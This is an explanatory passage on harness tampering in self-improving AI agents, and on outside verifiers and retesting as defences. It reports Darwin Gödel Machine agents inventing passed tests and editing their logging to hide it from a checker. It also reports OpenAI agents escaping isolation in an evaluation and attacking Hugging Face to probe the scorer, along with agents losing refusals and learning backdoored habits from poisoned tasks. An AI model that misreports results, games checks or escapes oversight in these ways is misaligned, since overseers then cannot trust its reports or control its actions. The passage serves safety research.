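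Tampering can be accidental. A proposer that tidies up the logging code may drop the failed runs, which raises the pass rate just as deliberately hiding them would.

### A check that the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code and favours high-scoring agents. Its agents sometimes tampered with their own evidence by reporting that a set of tests had all passed when they hadn't run any. In later steps, they treated the invented results as fact. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a separate experiment in which the system had to fix this fault. A program checked each agent's logs from three SWE-bench tasks for invented tool use and gave a score from 0 to 2.

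One agent scored 1.67 legitimately. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits but still invented tool use. It had changed its own logging so that the program could no longer recognize the invented use, despite instructions to leave that part of the logging alone.

Selecting by score alone would have favoured the agent that tampered. The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they saw more cases like this when it was visible. But hiding it wasn't enough, because the program relied on logs that the agents could change. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the researchers caught the problem because the system records every edit, and it calls for more work on preventing such attempts.

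Agents that don't edit their own harness may still target the scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked, not at stealing answers.

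### An audit of five systems

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for tampering in the published runs of five systems. They classified each suspect edit by the obligation it breaks and by what the affected code does: run a version of the agent, evaluate its output, select which version survives, record results, or pass material on to later rounds.

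| Obligation | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it |
| Representational fidelity | The record matches what happened |
| Procedural integrity | The calculation or decision follows its required procedure |
| Access boundaries | The action stays within its permissions |
| Protected state | Files and data under protection keep their required contents |
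| Provenance | Each item carries the right source, run and version |
| Completeness | Nothing required is missing |

For example, an edit that replaces a measured accuracy with a perfect score before saving it affects recording and breaks representational fidelity.

Both labels depend only on the code before and after the edit. This makes them easier to apply, because an auditor doesn't have to guess the proposer's intent or work out whether the score rose. It also makes the definition broader than the usual meaning of tampering, since an edit that loses some log entries can count as tampering even if the agent's score stays the same.

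Real edits don't come with reliable labels, so Wang and colleagues tested their auditors on planted edits. They took harness changes from Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows, and had a model insert pairs of edits at the same places in the code. Both edits in a pair seemed to serve the same purpose, but only one broke an obligation. The auditors had to find the bad edits within the whole change.

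| Auditor | Bad edits found | Harmless edits flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for this task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

When the researchers pointed to a passage and asked only whether it was tampering, Opus was right 90.4% of the time and Luna 89.6%. They chose Luna for the real runs because it was nearly as accurate on this test and far cheaper.

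In most systems, Luna flagged at least one edit in a large share of rounds. ADAS has a model write new agent designs. ScientistOne is an automated research system that changes its workspace but doesn't edit its own harness.

| System | Rounds with at least one flag | Average flags per round |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 |
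| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

One model produced these flags, and some will be false alarms. A round can contain many edits, each with a chance of a false flag. If that chance is 6.3% per harmless edit, three harmless edits would produce at least one false flag 18% of the time, which is about AFlow's entire rate. Reaching ADAS's rate would take about 29 harmless edits.

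Luna probably raises fewer false alarms on ordinary edits than on the planted harmless ones, which the researchers designed to resemble tampering. It also missed a quarter of the planted bad edits, so it may have missed real ones too. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of its output by hand, but the error rates come from planted edits, and in research on failure attribution, planted errors were a poor guide to natural ones. The percentages are therefore rough, although false alarms alone are unlikely to explain the highest ones.

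The types of tampering are even less certain. Luna assigned the right job in the harness to only 40.2% of the planted bad edits, counting those it missed as wrong. For example, the finding that 59% of the flags in Hyperagents concerned evaluation could change considerably with another auditor.

Wang and colleagues also traced the ancestry of the final best agents. These contained an average of 5.2 flagged edits in Hyperagents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, compared with 0.3 in AFlow. In the first two systems, some edits from before the tenth round were still active at the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 rounds. ADAS's published records were too incomplete to reconstruct its ancestry.

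These figures suggest that ordinary selection rarely removes flagged edits. But a flagged edit can survive without helping, because a child inherits most of its parent's code. So the figures don't show that tampering made the best agents win, or that their published scores are wrong. AFlow's figure may be low partly because its runs were short, at most 20 rounds.

### Accurate feedback, harmful lessons

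An agent can learn the wrong lesson from evidence that nobody has altered. For example, a customer who gets an unjustified refund may give a genuine high rating. *Your Agent May Misevolve* describes a simulated customer-service agent that stored its past actions and ratings. The agent's behaviour on ten test requests stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

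The researchers also gave seven models invented histories in which such shortcuts had worked. With these histories, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in an average of 71.8% of 40 cases. Without them, the models never did so. The results show how easily the models follow a tempting pattern, but the researchers wrote that pattern into the histories, so the results don't measure how often one would arise in real use.

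Learning from ordinary programming work also made agents more willing to follow harmful requests. The table shows how two agents responded to requests for harmful code before and after they improved themselves.

| What changed | Source of the lessons | Requests refused | Requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Three rounds of fixing software bugs | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow | 20 rounds on programming exercises | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

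The new workflow made three attempts and combined them, preferring the most detailed solution. This is useful for an ordinary exercise, but for a harmful request it favours the attempt that does the most damage. The cause is less clear for memory, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the stored strategies from the effect of a longer prompt.

Agents also wrote tools for one task and reused them unsafely in another. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the later runs were unsafe, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. One tool removed names and phone numbers from customer data. When the agent applied it to medical records, the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

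Simple safeguards helped only partly. Telling the agent with the bug-fixing memory to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Adding a safety instruction to the new workflow raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. These experiments used models from 2025, so the rates may differ for current ones. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on the model, because selecting only for solved programming tasks does nothing to preserve refusals that those tasks never test.

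Whoever supplies the training tasks can use them to teach agents a harmful habit. In Roesner and Kohno's successful runs, agents learned an unsafe coding habit from altered tasks and showed it in all 30 solutions to ordinary tasks, compared with none of 30 after training on clean tasks. The habit often survived further training on clean tasks, and in one system a panel of model reviewers let it through. Agents did not learn the habit with every model, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did not learn it until the researchers changed a prompt that had asked for general improvements. Asking for general improvements is therefore a useful precaution, as is checking where training tasks come from.

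### Unsafe programs that stay in use

A harmful change does less damage if the system stops using it once a test reveals the harm. But *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* describes two common rules that can keep an unsafe program running after such a test.

The experiments used programs that checked whether a user had permission to do something. The original program checked every time. Models then edited it to use fewer resources, for example by saving an earlier answer and checking again only when the user's access token changed. The edited program passed all the tests. The researchers then added a rule that let someone else withdraw the permission without changing the token. The edited program kept acting on the old answer, while the original was still correct.

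A system can keep an unsafe program by relying on old scores. In 22 of 48 searches, the system chose an unsafe program because it had scored well before the new rule, even though the archive contained a correct one in every case. In a matched comparison, retesting the archive and updating its scores reduced unsafe choices from 22 to 0. When measured with independently written tests, unsafe choices fell from 25 to 3, so the updated tests still missed some errors.

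It matters which program the system retests. In a related experiment with 72 searches, retesting only the program that the next edit would start from left 22 unsafe programs in use. Retesting the program about to run left none on the same tests.

The other way is to keep the current version whenever the system rejects every proposed edit. This is safe only if the current version is safe. With two models as editors, the current program and both proposed replacements failed in 14 cases. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while returning to the original made them all safe. If no earlier version passes the current tests, the system should pause until one does.

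Repairs also worked better when models edited the original code instead of the failed code. Of the same 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds when models edited the failed code, compared with one when they edited the original. Models editing the failed code probably kept returning to its mistaken assumption. The advantage of editing the original varied between models and was largest for Qwen3 Coder.

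Systems can still improve with these precautions. In another set of experiments, systems that tested every version fully, or returned to an earlier version that passed the current tests, finished with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run. That figure excludes the cost of testing, which the savings might not cover if a program is used only a few times. The original programs were also correct by design, and a real system may not have such a reliable version to return to.

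### The argument for an outside verifier

Shah and Kathrotia argue that an editable harness must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. A search keeps any edit that raises the recorded result. If the system can edit the code that produces or stores that result, some edits will raise it without improving the work, and they may be easier to find than real improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed only two edits to do this. After that, the evidence that could expose the problem passes through the altered code, so the system must be unable to edit at least one check.

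An outside verifier can still fail if it relies on logs that the agent can edit, so the logs need protection too. Permissions need it as well, because a system that can widen its own access may be able to reach the verifier and the logs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* also suggests giving the system a part that it can't modify and that can halt the rest.

An outside check can help even when nothing tampers with the results. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs to play Atari games, wrote tests for those programs, and revised both over ten rounds. GPT-5.5's final Pong program passed all the tests the model had written, but those tests didn't measure how well it played the real game, where it scored −21, the worst possible result.

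The researchers then added an outside check that ran the old and new programs on hidden games and rejected the new one if it did clearly worse. The agent learned only whether the check had accepted the change. The table gives average scores in the game Breakout across the models tested, with three runs per model. Random play scores 1.7, and a person scores about 30.

| Check on each change | Average score |
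|---|---|
| None | 9.1 |
| The agent's own tests, with rejected changes undone | 9.6 |
| Outside check, with only accept or reject shown | 21.5 |
| Outside check, with its scores shown to the agent | 15.4 |

The second row leaves out one model that ran out of time. Without any check, the other five averaged 9.8, so undoing rejected changes didn't help when the agent's own tests decided what to reject. Results varied widely between runs, but all six models did better with the outside check than with no check. About half the gain disappeared when the agent was shown the outside check's scores, probably because it began to adapt to them.

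Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on any test that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the test rejects a harmless change and $\beta$ the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Then

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \text{TV}(P_+, P_-),$$

where $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities of the visible evidence after harmless and harmful changes, and TV is the largest difference between them for any possible observation. Suppose a perfect score on the agent's own tests is almost as likely after a harmful change as after a harmless one, and nothing else separates the two cases by more than 0.2. The error rates then add up to at least 80%, however carefully the agent studies the evidence.

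An agent's own tests can still be informative under the formula. An outside check improves on them only if it provides evidence that better separates good changes from bad ones.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that runs separately from its grader. The agent works in a container that never holds the scoring code, the private tasks or the passwords. The grader runs elsewhere and doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it did. Before grading, the system rejects any edit to a protected file, and it holds suspiciously large gains for review.

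Separation has limits. Shah and Kathrotia point out that read-only storage can block direct changes to a verifier or log, but tracking the origin of stored memories mostly helps detect a problem after it enters the system. Separation also can't fix a weak test. The operators of the Infinity Machine wrote two verifiers that agents could exploit for a full round before anyone fixed them.

### Revising the verifier

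A verifier that nobody can change will eventually be wrong. In the permission experiments, the old tests were correct until a new rule made them incomplete. In Akhtyamov's banking simulation, outdated labels led the acceptance test to reject even the exactly correct edit. Locking a verifier to protect its correct judgments also preserves its mistakes, so someone has to revise it. An agent that works on the tasks every day may be the first to notice what has changed.

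This is a good objection to a frozen verifier, but an outside verifier doesn't have to be frozen. The agent can report a fault or suggest a new test, but it shouldn't put the change into effect itself, because it could then gain "by moving the target rather than improving the system" (*L3M*, 2026). In *L3M*'s example, an agent proposes changes to another agent's instructions and a person publishes them. The Infinity Machine likewise keeps proposed verifiers inactive until a person approves them, except in autonomous mode.

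A new verifier also needs evidence that it didn't produce. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes scoring a fixed set of candidates with the old verifier, the new one and a protected reference. This would show which decisions change and whether the changes agree with independent results. For the sales agent, a new verifier might reject ten runs that the old one had passed. The new verifier is probably better if an accountant finds wrong totals in nine of them, but it has become too strict if all the totals are correct.

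*Veritas*, which writes verifiers for agent tasks, applies a similar rule when it improves itself. Zhang and colleagues kept an edit only if it brought the system's verdicts closer to the official labels on validation tasks, so the standard for success came from outside the part being edited. A mechanical check also rejected edits that named a task or a benchmark.

But the labels can be wrong too, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified were. Another verifier added to check the labels would also need checking. At some point a person has to decide what counts as success, and reconsider that decision when the task changes. This makes revision slower, and people make mistakes, but a person is less likely than a verifier the agent wrote to make the same mistakes as the agent.

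Once a revised verifier takes effect, the system can no longer use the old verifier's scores to choose which version runs. It has to retest the current version, and any earlier version it might return to, with the new one.
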